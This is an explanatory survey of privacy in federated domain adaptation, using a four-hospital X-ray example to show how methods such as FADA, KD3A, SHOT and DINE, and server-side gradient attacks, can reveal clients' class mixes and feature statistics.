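# Privacy in federated domain adaptation: what clients can share without revealing their data distributions

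## What is federated domain adaptation, and what would reveal a client's data distribution?

Federated domain adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods for organisations that want a shared model but cannot pool their data, where the organisation that most needs the model has no labels. It combines two older fields: federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with several holders, and domain adaptation, which makes a model trained on one kind of data work on another. *Federated Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) put the two together and named the problem. Most work since has assumed that the unlabelled party has plenty of data; *FedDAF* (2025) is one of the few methods for a party that has little.

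For example, four hospitals might want software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Hospitals A, B and C have scans labeled with a radiologist's diagnosis. Hospital T has just bought a different make of scanner, which produces images with a different contrast, and nobody has had time to label them. T wants a model that works on its scans, but no hospital may send patient images to another.

### Clients, rounds and two kinds of shift

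Each hospital is a client, meaning a data holder that takes part in training and keeps its raw data. A, B and C are source clients and T is the target client. A server, run by one of them or by a third party, coordinates training in rounds. *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson, 2024) describes a round in which the server sends the current model to the clients, each client improves it on its own data and sends the result back, and the server combines the results into the next model. The basic method for combining them, FedAvg, averages the clients' model weights in proportion to how much data each client has. If A, B and C hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans, their models make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the average. Some designs use a plain average instead. *Dataset Dictionary Learning in a Wasserstein Space for Federated Domain Adaptation*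 (Fernandes Montesuma, Mayoue and colleagues, 2024) does this, and also leaves the target client out of this stage because it has no labels to train on.

A domain is a population of data with its own probability distribution, here one hospital's patients as imaged by that hospital's scanner. Let x be an image and y its label, the diagnosis. The literature mostly studies two idealized ways that domains can differ. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) differs between domains, but the correct diagnosis for a given image, described by p(y|x), stays the same. T's new scanner is roughly an example. Under label shift, the disease frequencies p(y) differ, but each disease looks the same in both domains, so p(x|y) is unchanged.

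*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still running in January, when it flags 5%. If the only input were "has a cough", an epidemic would raise the chance that a cougher has pneumonia. A method built for covariate shift would then give wrong results, because it assumes that p(y|x) stays the same. Hospitals usually differ by both covariate shift and label shift at once.

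### Why a low error at the target takes information from both sides

What can hospital T expect from a model trained elsewhere? The standard answer is an upper bound on its error. In the form that Feng, You and colleagues (2021), in *KD3A*, use for several sources, it reads:

error on T ≤ Σₖ αₖ · ( error on source k + ½ · d(source k, T) ) + λ

The αₖ are non-negative weights that add up to one and set how much each source counts. The term d is a divergence, a measure of how different two domains are for the kind of classifier in use. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source images and how often they disagree on target images. The constant λ depends on how well the best single classifier could do on the source and target domains together.

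For one source, the bound follows from three inequalities. Let h be the trained model and h* the best joint classifier. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target data. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on source data plus ½d, and their disagreement rate on source data is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½d + λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

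Suppose hospital A's model has a 4% error rate on A's own scans, but those scans look very unlike T's, and half the divergence is 0.30. Hospital B's model has an 8% error rate on B's scans, and half the divergence is 0.05. If λ is 0.02, the bound is 0.36 with all the weight on A and 0.15 with all the weight on B. B's model is the safer choice despite its higher error rate, but nobody can know that without some measure of how similar each hospital's data is to T's.

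Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), who developed the theory, acknowledge in *A theory of learning from different domains* that such bounds are loose. In their experiments on product reviews, the distance alone was well above one half for two of the source domains. They still found the bound useful because its shape is similar to that of the true error curve, so the setting that minimises the bound also tends to give low error.

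They also gave a recipe for estimating a divergence of this kind without any labels. Mix unlabelled source images with unlabelled target images and train a classifier to say which are which. If it misplaces a fraction a of the source images and a fraction b of the target images, the divergence is 2(1 − a − b). A perfect separator gives 2, the maximum, and a separator that does no better than chance gives 0. (Strictly, this recipe is for a simpler divergence over single classifiers; the bound uses pairs, which form a richer class.)

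The separator needs examples from both hospitals, which is a problem in a federation. Feng and colleagues raise the same problem with the other common distance measures, which compare source and target data pair by pair. Peng and colleagues avoid it by giving the separator only features, the lists of numbers into which a network's encoder turns each image, and they consider this consistent with the rule that data stays where it is. Feng and colleagues object that the clients must then synchronise after every small batch of data, which requires a lot of communication and creates a way for information to leak.

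More basically, a well-trained separator gives, for any image, the odds that it came from T rather than from A. Those odds estimate the ratio of T's density to A's density at that image. Since hospital A knows its own distribution, it can use these ratios to reweight its own scans to resemble T's.

### A worked case: the weights give away the class mix

Label shift is another example of this. Hospital A trained its classifier on a set in which half the scans were healthy and half showed pneumonia. At T, 90% of scans are healthy and 10% show pneumonia. A's classifier will call pneumonia too often at T because pneumonia was more common in its training set.

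The usual correction weights each training example by its class's share at the target divided by that class's share at the source. Healthy scans get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and pneumonia scans get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. One can also correct the model's output instead. If the model gives a scan a 50% chance of pneumonia, the corrected probability at T is 10%, because the odds are multiplied by 0.2 / 1.8, or one ninth.

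Anyone who knows the weights and A's mix can recover T's mix by multiplying them, since 1.8 × 0.5 = 90% and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Hospital A always knows its own mix, so if T sends A the weights that A needs to retrain, A can calculate T's case mix exactly.

T has no labels, so where would it get the weights? Lipton and colleagues showed that it can work them out from A's classifier, even an inaccurate one. Say the classifier recognises 80% of healthy scans and 90% of pneumonia scans at A. At T it will flag 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27% of scans as pneumonia. Under label shift the classifier's error rates within each class are the same at both hospitals, so two equations in two unknowns link the 27% to the weights:

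0.40 · w(healthy) + 0.05 · w(pneumonia) = 0.73

0.10 · w(healthy) + 0.45 · w(pneumonia) = 0.27

The coefficients are the shares of A's scans that fall in each combination of predicted and true class, and the solution is again 1.8 and 0.2. A can therefore compute T's true rate of pneumonia from the single figure "we flagged 27%", even though sharing it looks harmless. In practice T's figure comes from a finite sample, so the estimate is noisy. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) adds a correction for small target samples.

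How much each hospital reveals depends on which one does the calculation. If A sends T the table of coefficients and T does the calculation itself, T sends nothing, but A discloses its own class mix, because the table's column totals give that mix. A could avoid this by training as though its classes were equally common and sending only the error rates within each class. Neither hospital then states its mix to the other, though the model that A sends may still carry traces of A's mix.

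Listo Zec and colleagues do the opposite and give the server every client's class shares, including the target's. The server then looks for a weighted average of the sources that matches the target. For example, if one hospital has a 50/50 class split and another has 95/5, weights of 1/9 and 8/9 match a 90/10 target exactly. They call the disclosure a "small privacy cost" and give the example of retailers who would not show their sales shares to each other but might show them to a neutral coordinator. This is reasonable where such a coordinator exists, but adaptation then depends on the same information the retailers want to hide.

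### What a distribution can mean as a secret

"The client's data distribution" covers at least four different secrets, and a method can keep one of them while giving away another.

The simplest property of a client's data distribution is its class proportions, also called the label distribution. For example, 10% of T's scans show pneumonia. With K classes, K − 1 numbers specify the proportions.

Feature averages and spreads describe what the inputs look like. If the encoder turns each scan into 2,048 numbers, T's averages are 2,048 values, and the variances and covariances add about 2.1 million more. Two hospitals with the same rate of pneumonia can have very different feature statistics because their scanners or the ages of their patients differ.

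A single property of the population, such as the share of T's patients who are women, may have nothing to do with the task. *QuanText* (2026) describes keeping such a property private as protecting "a global property of the private dataset", such as the proportion of samples with some attribute. An attacker may only want to know whether the property occurs at all, such as whether T treats any patients from a certain clinic. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as the special case where one of the two candidate shares is zero.

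The full density gives the probability of every possible input and label. Whoever has it can work out the class proportions, the averages and any other property that shows in the data, and can generate artificial scans that look like T's.

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) also distinguishes the properties of a dataset from those of the population behind it. A hospital may want to hide the fraction of its own patients who have a disease, even if the disease's prevalence in the region is public. A company may instead want to hide the properties of the customer population it has chosen to target. A property's values in the dataset and the population are nearly equal when the dataset is large, but they can differ widely when it is small.

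All of these differ from secrets about one record, such as whether Mrs Jones's scan was in the training set, what her diagnosis is, or what the scan looks like, if somebody can rebuild it. Protecting one kind of secret does not protect the other. T could publish its 10% figure, computed over many thousands of patients, with almost no consequence for any of them, and a thief who stole one scan would learn almost nothing about the mix. Differential privacy, the best-known formal guarantee, limits how much any single record can change the output, so it addresses secrets about records.

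In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that revealing a data distribution doesn't threaten personal privacy much, because a general property of a training set discloses hardly anything about a specific person in it. He makes an exception for federated learning where a client's data concerns one or a few people. For example, if the client is a smartphone and the data is its owner's health readings, the properties of the dataset describe the owner.

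He is right about individuals in large datasets, but institutions have their own reasons to keep their data distributions private. Zhang and colleagues mention a hospital's mortality rate, the split of male and female drivers that an insurer covers, and customer demographics that would expose a marketing strategy. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of an online shop that learns a competitor's best-selling products from the competitor's recommender system. A manufacturer that joins a federation to train a fault detector is the most directly exposed, because its defect rate is the share of its examples in the class "faulty". In each case a rival would profit from the information, and the likely members of a federation are rivals in the same trade.

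### Who might look

The server sees more than any other party. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) list what it holds in an ordinary system: the combined model after every round, each client's own model or gradients (the directions in which the client's data would push the model's weights), the identity of the clients that took part, the labels each client owns and sometimes the size of its dataset. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it receives. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) contrasts this with a malicious server, which may alter the model it sends out or distort the training. Even an honest-but-curious server can work out a client's class proportions from the gradients of the network's last layer, as *Fed-Listing* (2026) shows.

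Another client sees less than the server does. In each round it joins, it has its own data, its own model and the combined model, so it sees the other clients' models only in combined form. With fewer clients, the combined model hides each one's contribution less well. But a fellow client may be a competitor with more interest in the others' data distributions than the server has, and it has realistic data of the same kind on which to test an attack.

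An outsider sees only the finished model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes outsiders who have the model's internal weights, as the owner of a device that runs the model may, from those who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It describes the natural privacy goal as limiting the server's ability to reconstruct an individual client's input data, since federated learning aims to model patterns across the whole population of clients. That goal is sensible for phones, but with four hospitals it doesn't cover a pattern in one hospital's patients, which is neither an input record nor a pattern of the whole population.

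### The distribution inference game

Deciding whether something leaks a distribution requires a test with a definite outcome. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines such a test as a game between a trainer and an adversary, an approach borrowed from cryptography. Both players know a public distribution, such as chest X-rays in general, and two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. For example, G₀ could set the share of X-rays showing pneumonia to 10%, and G₁ could set it to 30%.

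1. The trainer tosses a fair coin to pick G₀ or G₁.
2. The trainer draws a training set from the public distribution as altered by the chosen rule.
3. The trainer trains a model on that set.
4. The adversary receives the model.
5. The adversary guesses which rule the trainer used.

The adversary's advantage is the absolute difference between its chance of answering "G₁" when the rule was G₁ and its chance of answering "G₁" when the rule was G₀. Blind guessing gives 0, and always answering correctly gives 1. An adversary who is right 80% of the time under either rule has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The adversary needs two hypotheses worth distinguishing and some data of its own from which to build examples of each, but it doesn't need to have seen the trainer's data.

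In a simple attack that Suri and Evans call the loss test, the adversary runs the model on two test sets, one with 10% pneumonia cases and one with 30%, and guesses that the training data had the same proportion as the set with the higher accuracy. The test fails when one set is easier for any model, so they also use a version in which the adversary first trains a few models of its own to calibrate the comparison.

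A raw success rate can mislead, because a share of 10% is easy to tell from 90%, while 50% is hard to tell from 52%. Suri and Evans therefore convert the success rate into the number of records an ideal statistician would need to draw from the training distribution to do equally well. At 95% accuracy, telling a share of 50% from 100% corresponds to two or three records, and telling 50% from 52% to about 42.

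When the adversary estimates the share itself, the number of records the leak is equivalent to is α(1 − α) divided by the squared error, where α is the true share. In their strongest result of this sort, a model predicted patients' age groups from hand X-rays, and an adversary with full access to its weights tried to estimate the proportion of female patients. The leak was equivalent to 269 records on average, which near an even split means a typical error of about three percentage points. The same kind of attack on the proportion of women in a census dataset leaked the equivalent of about 9 records, an error of some 17 points. The size of the leak therefore depends heavily on the data and the model.

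The game has only two candidate distributions, both chosen by the adversary, so it does not directly cover such estimates. Hartmann and colleagues extended it to any set of candidates and scored the adversary's guess by its distance from the truth. The advantage is then the improvement over the best guess possible without the model. For a share that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, always guessing one half is off by 0.25 on average, so an attack that is off by 0.05 on average has an advantage of 0.20. If the distance compares whole distributions, the same game also covers attempts to estimate the full density. One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

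Neither version was designed for a federation. Suri and Evans assume an adversary who cannot observe or influence training, whereas a server sees every round. They note that the game could be adapted by giving the adversary more information. Adapting it to the four hospitals takes only a small change. The coin changes only T's data, and in step 4 the adversary receives what the chosen observer would: all of T's messages for a server, the combined models for a fellow client, or the final model for an outsider.

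Suri and Evans also point out that distribution inference is hard to separate from the ordinary purpose of machine learning, which is to capture the statistical properties of a distribution. Adaptation makes the two even harder to separate, because a model that has adapted well to a hospital with 90% healthy scans should outperform an unadapted one on test data with that mix. An outsider can look for that advantage using only the calibrated loss test.

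## What do methods that share models or predictions send?

A hospital with labelled scans can help T in four ways without handing the scans over. It can exchange features with T while both train, upload its model in every round, pass on one finished model, or keep the model and answer queries about T's scans. Researchers developed a method for each between 2019 and 2023, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 build on them. Their developers all present them as good for privacy, but the methods differ a lot in what each party ends up holding.

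### Adversarial alignment: feature vectors after every batch

The method that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2019 goes by the name FADA. Every hospital has its own encoder, and each pair of a source and the target has a discriminator, a small network that guesses from a feature vector which of the two hospitals produced it. It does the same job as the separator that estimates a divergence, except that its mistakes now steer the training. For hospitals A and T, one step goes like this:

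1. A and T each draw a small batch of scans. A updates its encoder and classifier on its labelled batch in the ordinary way.
2. Both hospitals run their batches through their encoders, and the discriminator D receives the feature vectors. If D(f) is the probability it gives to "vector f came from A", it learns by minimising the average of −log D(f) over A's vectors plus the average of −log(1 − D(f)) over T's.
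3. Both encoders change so that D makes more mistakes. T's encoder lowers the average of −log D(f) over its own vectors, which makes its features look more like A's.
4. A trains further small networks that separate the features useful in any hospital from those peculiar to A.

After all the sources have had a turn, T's encoder and classifier are updated with a weighted combination of the sources' encoders and classifiers. A source gets more weight if T's feature vectors form tighter clusters after an update with that source's gradients. Every client then draws a new batch.

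Peng and colleagues do not say who runs D. Communication was not their focus, so they simulated the whole federation on a single machine. In a real federation, whoever runs D needs vectors from both hospitals, so this choice determines who learns what. If A runs it, T sends A a vector for every scan, and A sends back the direction in which each vector should move. If T runs it, A sends its vectors to T. If a server runs it, the server collects vectors from both. Whoever assembles T's model also receives the sources' encoders and classifiers for every batch.

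With the larger of the two image networks in the experiments, each vector has 2,048 numbers, so a batch of 50 scans produces 102,400. After one pass through the data, the party running D has a vector for every scan T owns. These vectors are a sample from T's feature distribution, as large as T's dataset, and the party can use them to compute the averages, covariances or any other statistic of the features. If A runs D, it can also apply its own classifier to T's vectors and count the pneumonia cases. The classifier should work well on them, since that is the purpose of the training.

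Successful alignment reduces what later batches reveal. Peng and colleagues trained a separator on the finished features and found the two sides harder to tell apart than with features from an unadapted network. But the early batches have already been sent by then, and alignment shouldn't be perfect anyway. If T's features had exactly the same distribution as A's, A's classifier would flag pneumonia equally often at both hospitals, although the true rates are 50% and 10%. To be accurate at T, a model needs features that still reflect T's class mix.

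*Multi-site fMRI Analysis Using Privacy-preserving Federated Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for recognising autism from brain scans at four American sites, where the share of autistic participants ranged from 44% to 63%. The target site reduces each input to 16 features, adds random noise and sends the result to the source side, which holds the discriminator. All sites also add noise to their model weights, which a server averages every 20 training steps.

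The noise on the features is small, about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Because its mean is zero, it mostly cancels when the recipient averages over many scans, so it protects the site's overall statistics less than it protects a single vector. Li and colleagues relate the noise on the weights to differential privacy, but they could not compute how much one record can change a deep network's weights. They assumed a value for simplicity, so the guarantee is unproven.

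Later methods compare the domains differently. *FACT* (2023) is still adversarial, but pairs of source clients start each round from each other's models, and the differences between the results serve as the adversary. *Scaling Unsupervised Multi-Source Federated Domain Adaptation through Group-Wise Discrepancy Minimization* (2025) compares groups of domains so that a federation can include more sources.

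### Distillation: a whole model and a dataset size in each round

Feng and colleagues designed KD3A so that clients don't have to communicate after every batch. It uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate the predictions of others. The target client, T, sends its current model to the sources, and each source trains it for one pass through its own data. Each source then sends T the complete trained model and the number of records it trained on. T does the rest itself, so it also acts as the server.

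T has no labels, so it creates them with a procedure called the knowledge vote. Suppose that, for one scan, A's model assigns a 95% probability to pneumonia, B's assigns 92% to healthy, and C's assigns 60% to pneumonia.

1. A confidence gate removes the models that are unsure. With a gate of 90%, C's model drops out. (Feng and colleagues raise the gate from 80% to 95% during training.)
2. T adds up the remaining predictions. Pneumonia gets 0.95 + 0.08 = 1.03 and healthy gets 0.05 + 0.92 = 0.97, so pneumonia wins and B's model drops out.
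3. T averages the models that are left. The scan gets the label "95% pneumonia" with weight 1, because one model supports it. If B's model had agreed, the weight would be 2.

If no model passes the gate, T averages all the models' predictions and gives the scan a weight of 0.001. T then trains a model on its own scans with these labels and treats it as one more source.

To combine the models, T needs to know how much each source helps. It scores a set of sources by adding up, over all its scans, the voted label's weight times its top probability. A source's contribution is the drop in this score when T leaves that source out. Suppose T has 2,500 scans and sources A, B and C have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000. The extra model gets T's share of all scans, 2,500 / 12,500 = 0.2. The sources split the remaining 0.8 in proportion to dataset size times contribution. If their contributions are 100, 400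 and 200, A gets 0.24, B gets 0.48 and C gets 0.08. FedAvg would give A twice the weight of B.

None of this requires T to see source data. Feng and colleagues also wanted to reduce the divergence between the sources and T. This normally takes data from both sides, but they used information already in the uploaded models.

Many image networks have BatchNorm layers, which rescale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. During training a layer uses the averages of the current batch, but it also keeps a running average and a running variance for later use. These two running values are part of the model and travel with it. KD3A trains the target model on the following loss, which T can compute from its own scans and the uploaded models alone:

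loss = Σₗ Σₖ αₖ · ( ‖ m(T, l) − m(k, l) ‖² + ‖ s(T, l) − s(k, l) ‖² )

Here l runs over the BatchNorm layers and k over the sources, including the extra one, and αₖ is the weight of source k. The vector m(k, l) holds each feature's average at layer l on source k's data, and s(k, l) holds the average of each feature's square. T reads m(k, l) from the uploaded model and gets s(k, l) by adding the stored variance to the square of the average. It computes m(T, l) and s(T, l) from its own batches. The loss is zero when T's features match every source's in average and variance at every layer.

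The formula comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, with a quadratic kernel. The full kernel also compares the average product of every pair of features. A BatchNorm layer doesn't store products of different features, so of these products the loss uses only the squares, and the covariances stay with the client.

The loss works because each client's upload contains moments of its own feature distribution, which an attacker can read directly. ResNet-101, which Feng and colleagues used on their larger image benchmarks, has 104 BatchNorm layers with 52,672 features in total, so each client uploads 105,344 stored averages and variances per round.

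The moments are also determined more by the client's own data than the rest of the model is. Under the usual setting, each new batch has a weight of one tenth in the running average, so after 50 batches the client's starting value has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Hospital A has 120 batches of 50 scans in a pass, so the moments it uploads come almost entirely from its own patients. C has only 20 batches, so about 12% of its value still comes from the model it received. T sent that model, so it can subtract that contribution.

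Such moments can reveal a class mix. Suppose a feature averages 1.0 on healthy scans and 3.0 on pneumonia scans at every hospital. A hospital with a pneumonia share of p stores an average of 1 + 2p, so a stored 2.0 means 50% and a stored 1.2 means 10%. T can estimate the two class averages from its own scans and their voted labels. In practice, a different scanner also shifts the averages, so no single feature is reliable, but an attacker has thousands to work with. The moments also contain information about the scanner. *Incremental Pseudo-Labeling for Black-Box Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a method that redraws target images in the style of the unseen source data, using only what the source model's BatchNorm layers store.

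T's own moments are shared too. Feng and colleagues found that T can skip training on the loss and get the same performance by calculating the averages that minimise it and writing them directly into the target model. These are weighted averages of all the moments, including those of the extra model trained on T's scans. When T sends out the target model for the next round, each source receives averages in which T's moments have a weight of 0.2 in the example above.

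At the end of a round, T holds every source's model, dataset size and moments, while each source holds the merged model. Feng and colleagues call the method privacy-preserving and support this with an attack that tries to rebuild training images from gradients. The attack recovered images from FADA but not from KD3A, and they attribute the difference to KD3A's infrequent communication. This is evidence about single records, but infrequent communication doesn't protect the moments, because one upload contains a full set.

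A client could reset the running values before uploading. T would then have to fill the BatchNorm layers with statistics from its own scans, an older adaptation technique called AdaBN. Feng and colleagues found that most of KD3A's accuracy came from the knowledge vote, so the loss might be modest. The other weights would still depend on the client's data.

### Source-free adaptation: one finished model

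The sources in KD3A upload in every round. *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT, in which a source sends its model only once. SHOT splits the network into an encoder and a final classifier layer. T freezes the classifier and retrains the encoder until T's scans produce features that fit the classifier.

Without labels, T trains the model to make a confident prediction for each scan and varied predictions across scans. To get this variety, T minimises Σ p̂ₖ log p̂ₖ, where p̂ₖ is the average probability that the model gives to class k. For two classes, this sum is −0.69 when the classes are equally common and −0.33 when the split is 90/10, so minimising it pushes the predictions towards an even split, which is wrong for T. SHOT avoids exchanging information about class proportions by assuming that they are equal.

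T also labels its own scans. It averages its feature vectors for each class, weighting each scan by its predicted probability of belonging to that class, and then relabels every scan according to the nearest average. This all happens inside T, so the source learns nothing about T, although T holds the source's complete model. This design protects the target more than any other in this group.

The source, by contrast, sends a model that carries information about its data distribution. Liang and colleagues write that T should keep the classifier frozen because it "encodes the distribution information of unseen source data". Their training recipe pulls the features of each class towards that class's weight vector in the last layer, so the layer is in effect a list of typical directions, one per class. It resembles a set of prototypes, the average feature vectors that other methods send on purpose.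 Their network also uses BatchNorm, so sending the model also sends the source's moments.

They say that the setting "helps protect the privacy in the source domain" and give individual hospital profiles as an example. Sending a model surely protects privacy better than sending the dataset. On one benchmark, the model takes up 173 megabytes and the images 7,885. But a hospital's profile is a description of its data distribution, and they say themselves that the classifier contains part of that distribution.

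*FedSCAl* (2025) applies source-free adaptation to a federation, where several clients without labels start from one trained source model and improve it together through a server. These clients have to send updates, whereas under SHOT they send nothing.

### Black-box adaptation: answers to queries

A source can also keep its model and offer an interface, such as a cloud service, that takes an input and returns a prediction. *DINE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for withholding the model. A generative network might recover source data from it, and if T received the model, it would have to use the same architecture, which may be too large for it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Black-Box Source Models* (2021) adds that the source can sell access this way and limit misuse.

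The version of this setting with several sources is called B²FDA, short for federated domain adaptation with black-box models. *UFDA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as one where the target client can access only the sources' interfaces. *Co-MDA* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2023) presents one method for it. The paper's stated motivation is that someone with a source's gradients or parameters can reconstruct its raw data, and most earlier federated methods require access to one or the other.

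In *DINE*, a source can return as little as its top diagnosis for a scan and the probability of that diagnosis. T sends each scan to every source only once, at the beginning. If there are five possible diagnoses and a source replies "pneumonia, 0.7", T spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other four, giving each 0.075. T averages these completed predictions across the sources and trains its own model to imitate the averages. After every pass through the data, T mixes its model's current predictions into the averages, so that the sources' mistakes gradually lose influence. A last phase of training uses T's scans alone.

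Liang and colleagues call the approach "safe" because T sees neither the source data nor the source model. This reduces what the sources share, since each sends only one class and one number per scan, with no weights or BatchNorm moments.

T, by contrast, has to send its scans to A, B and C, because a cloud service cannot classify a scan that it hasn't received. Federated learning was supposed to keep these images local. Each source then has all of T's unlabelled scans and can compute any statistic of them. It also produces the predictions itself, so A gets the 27% figure that reveals T's class mix. The privacy claims made for these methods concern the sources, but these methods are the least private in this section for the target.

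T has some ways around this, each with a drawback. The sources could give T a sealed program to run on its own machines, but T may then be able to extract the model. T could also send the sources public or generated images instead of its own and learn from the answers, but it would then be training on images unlike its patients'.

UFDA, the method of Liu, Chen and colleagues, reduces the answers further, to a class name without a confidence score. They did this mainly for accuracy, because a source's model can be very confident about a disease that T's patients don't have. T collects the class names from all sources as candidate labels and works out which classes it shares with them. For this it needs each source's list of classes, so a hospital that lists tuberculosis reveals to T that it treats tuberculosis patients, and for rare conditions that may be all a competitor wants to know.

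In most recent work, the target client still queries the source model. *Label space induced pseudo label refinement* (2025) cleans up the labels that several source models return, and *Black-Box Time-Series Domain Adaptation via Cross-Prompt Foundation Models* (2025) extends the setting from images to time series. An exception is a 2025 method based on fuzzy logic, summarised in *Autonomous Source Knowledge Selection in Multi-Domain Adaptation* (2025), which builds the target model in a federation by simulating the sources' predictions, without access to source data or source models. *Dual-Teacher Distillation with Subnetwork Rectification for Black-Box Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting as one where the source model "can only be queried using target samples", so T's records still have to reach the source's model.

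## What can a server infer from model updates and predictions?

When hospital B uploads its model at the end of a round, the server can subtract the model B started from, which it still has, and see how training on B's data changed every weight. In KD3A the target client can do this for each source, and in FedAvg whoever runs the server can. The easiest private information to infer from the difference is B's class mix, because the network's last layer reflects it almost directly.

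### Why the last layer gives away the class mix

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias of that class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one scan is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the correct class.

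Let z_c be the score of class c and p_c its probability, and let y_c be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss for one scan is then

loss = −z(correct) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_c is −y_c, and the derivative of the second is p_c. A class's bias adds directly to its score, so the bias has the same derivative, p_c − y_c. Averaging over all of a client's scans gives

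gradient of the bias of class c = average predicted probability of c − share of c in the data

Suppose 60% of B's scans are healthy, 30% show bacterial pneumonia and 10% show viral pneumonia. The model B received assigns these classes average probabilities of 56%, 27% and 17%. The three bias gradients are −0.04, −0.03 and +0.07. Anyone who knows the average predictions can subtract the gradients from them to get B's mix: 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60, 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30 and 0.17 − 0.07 = 0.10.

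Leaving the biases out of the last layer doesn't remove the leak. In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) explain that the gradient of each weight is the same difference, p_c − y_c, multiplied by a feature. In many networks the features are never negative, so for a single scan only the correct class has negative gradients. For a batch, an attacker can add up the gradients of each class's weights and divide by the typical size of the features.

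The server doesn't have B's scans, so it has to estimate the average predictions. In the first round this is easy, because an untrained network gives nearly the same output for any input and the server can feed it random noise. Later the predictions depend on the scans. If the server has some labelled scans of its own, it can measure the average probabilities that the model gives to each true class:

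| True class | Healthy | Bacterial | Viral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bacterial | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Viral | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

B's unknown shares h, b and v must then satisfy

0.80h + 0.20b + 0.20v − h = −0.04

0.10h + 0.60b + 0.30v − b = −0.03

h + b + v = 1

The only solution is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Lipton and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to get the target's class weights from a classifier's error rates. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2024 attack by Chen and Vikalo that solves a similar system.

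In practice, the calculation is less accurate partly because clients take many training steps before they upload. The server can divide the total change in a bias by the learning rate and the number of steps to get an average gradient, but the model's predictions change during those steps. DLF, a 2022 method, assumes that they change linearly between the first model and the last.

The signal also shrinks as the model improves, so small errors in the table matter more. A model that gives every scan a probability of 1 for the correct class has a gradient of zero whatever the class mix.

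The third is specific to domain adaptation. B's scanner may differ from the one that produced the server's scans. Suppose the model is less confident on B's healthy scans, giving them average probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, while the other two rows of the table still hold. B's gradients become −0.10, 0 and +0.10. Solving with its old table, the server gets 75% healthy, 21% bacterial and 4% viral. It overestimates the share of healthy scans by 15 points because of a fairly small difference between the scanners.

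This attack also applies to a client without labels if it trains on guessed ones, because the same formula returns the proportion of each label among its guesses. SHOT keeps the classifier frozen, so clients in a federation that does the same could omit the last layer from their updates.

### Attacks that learn from simulated clients

The server can avoid solving equations by simulating clients whose class mix it knows and training a second model to recognise how each mix affects an update.

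Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispers of Data*, designed an attack of this kind for an honest-but-curious server that sees each client's model in every round. The server needs labelled data for the same classes, which it collects from elsewhere. The attack works as follows:

1. The server estimates the size of the victim's dataset. It trains a simulated client and keeps changing the amount of data until the gradients are about as large as the victim's.
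2. It creates many simulated clients of that size with different class mixes. They start each round from the real combined model but never contribute to it.
3. After every round it measures each simulated client's accuracy on each class, using a test set. A model usually does better on classes it has seen more often.
4. It trains a recurrent network, a type suited to sequences, to predict the class mix from this record of accuracies.
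5. It records the same accuracies for the victim's models and feeds them to the network.

Step 3 uses only the model's behaviour, so the attack does not depend on the exact values in the last layer. The attack still worked when clients added noise to their updates, but with larger errors.

Ma and colleagues trained the network on 900 simulated clients with 3,000 to 5,000 records each and tested it on 300 others. The attack can be scored by its total error, the sum over all classes of the gap between the true and estimated shares. Total error runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the fraction of records that the attacker puts in the wrong class. The scanner mismatch above produced a total error of 0.30.

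On three image datasets, with class mixes drawn so that every possible mix was equally likely, the attack's total error was 0.07 to 0.08. With ten classes, always guessing equal shares would give an average error of about 0.70. Decaf, an earlier attack that reads the last layer, did nearly as well as this attack on two of the datasets but had an error of 0.29 on the third, a set of facial expression photographs.

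The attack revealed almost nothing about the class proportions of nearly balanced clients, where each class was within 10% of its equal share. Its error was 0.04 to 0.06, while always guessing equal shares would give an error of about 0.05. The same holds for Decaf, which did slightly better on two of the three datasets in this test.

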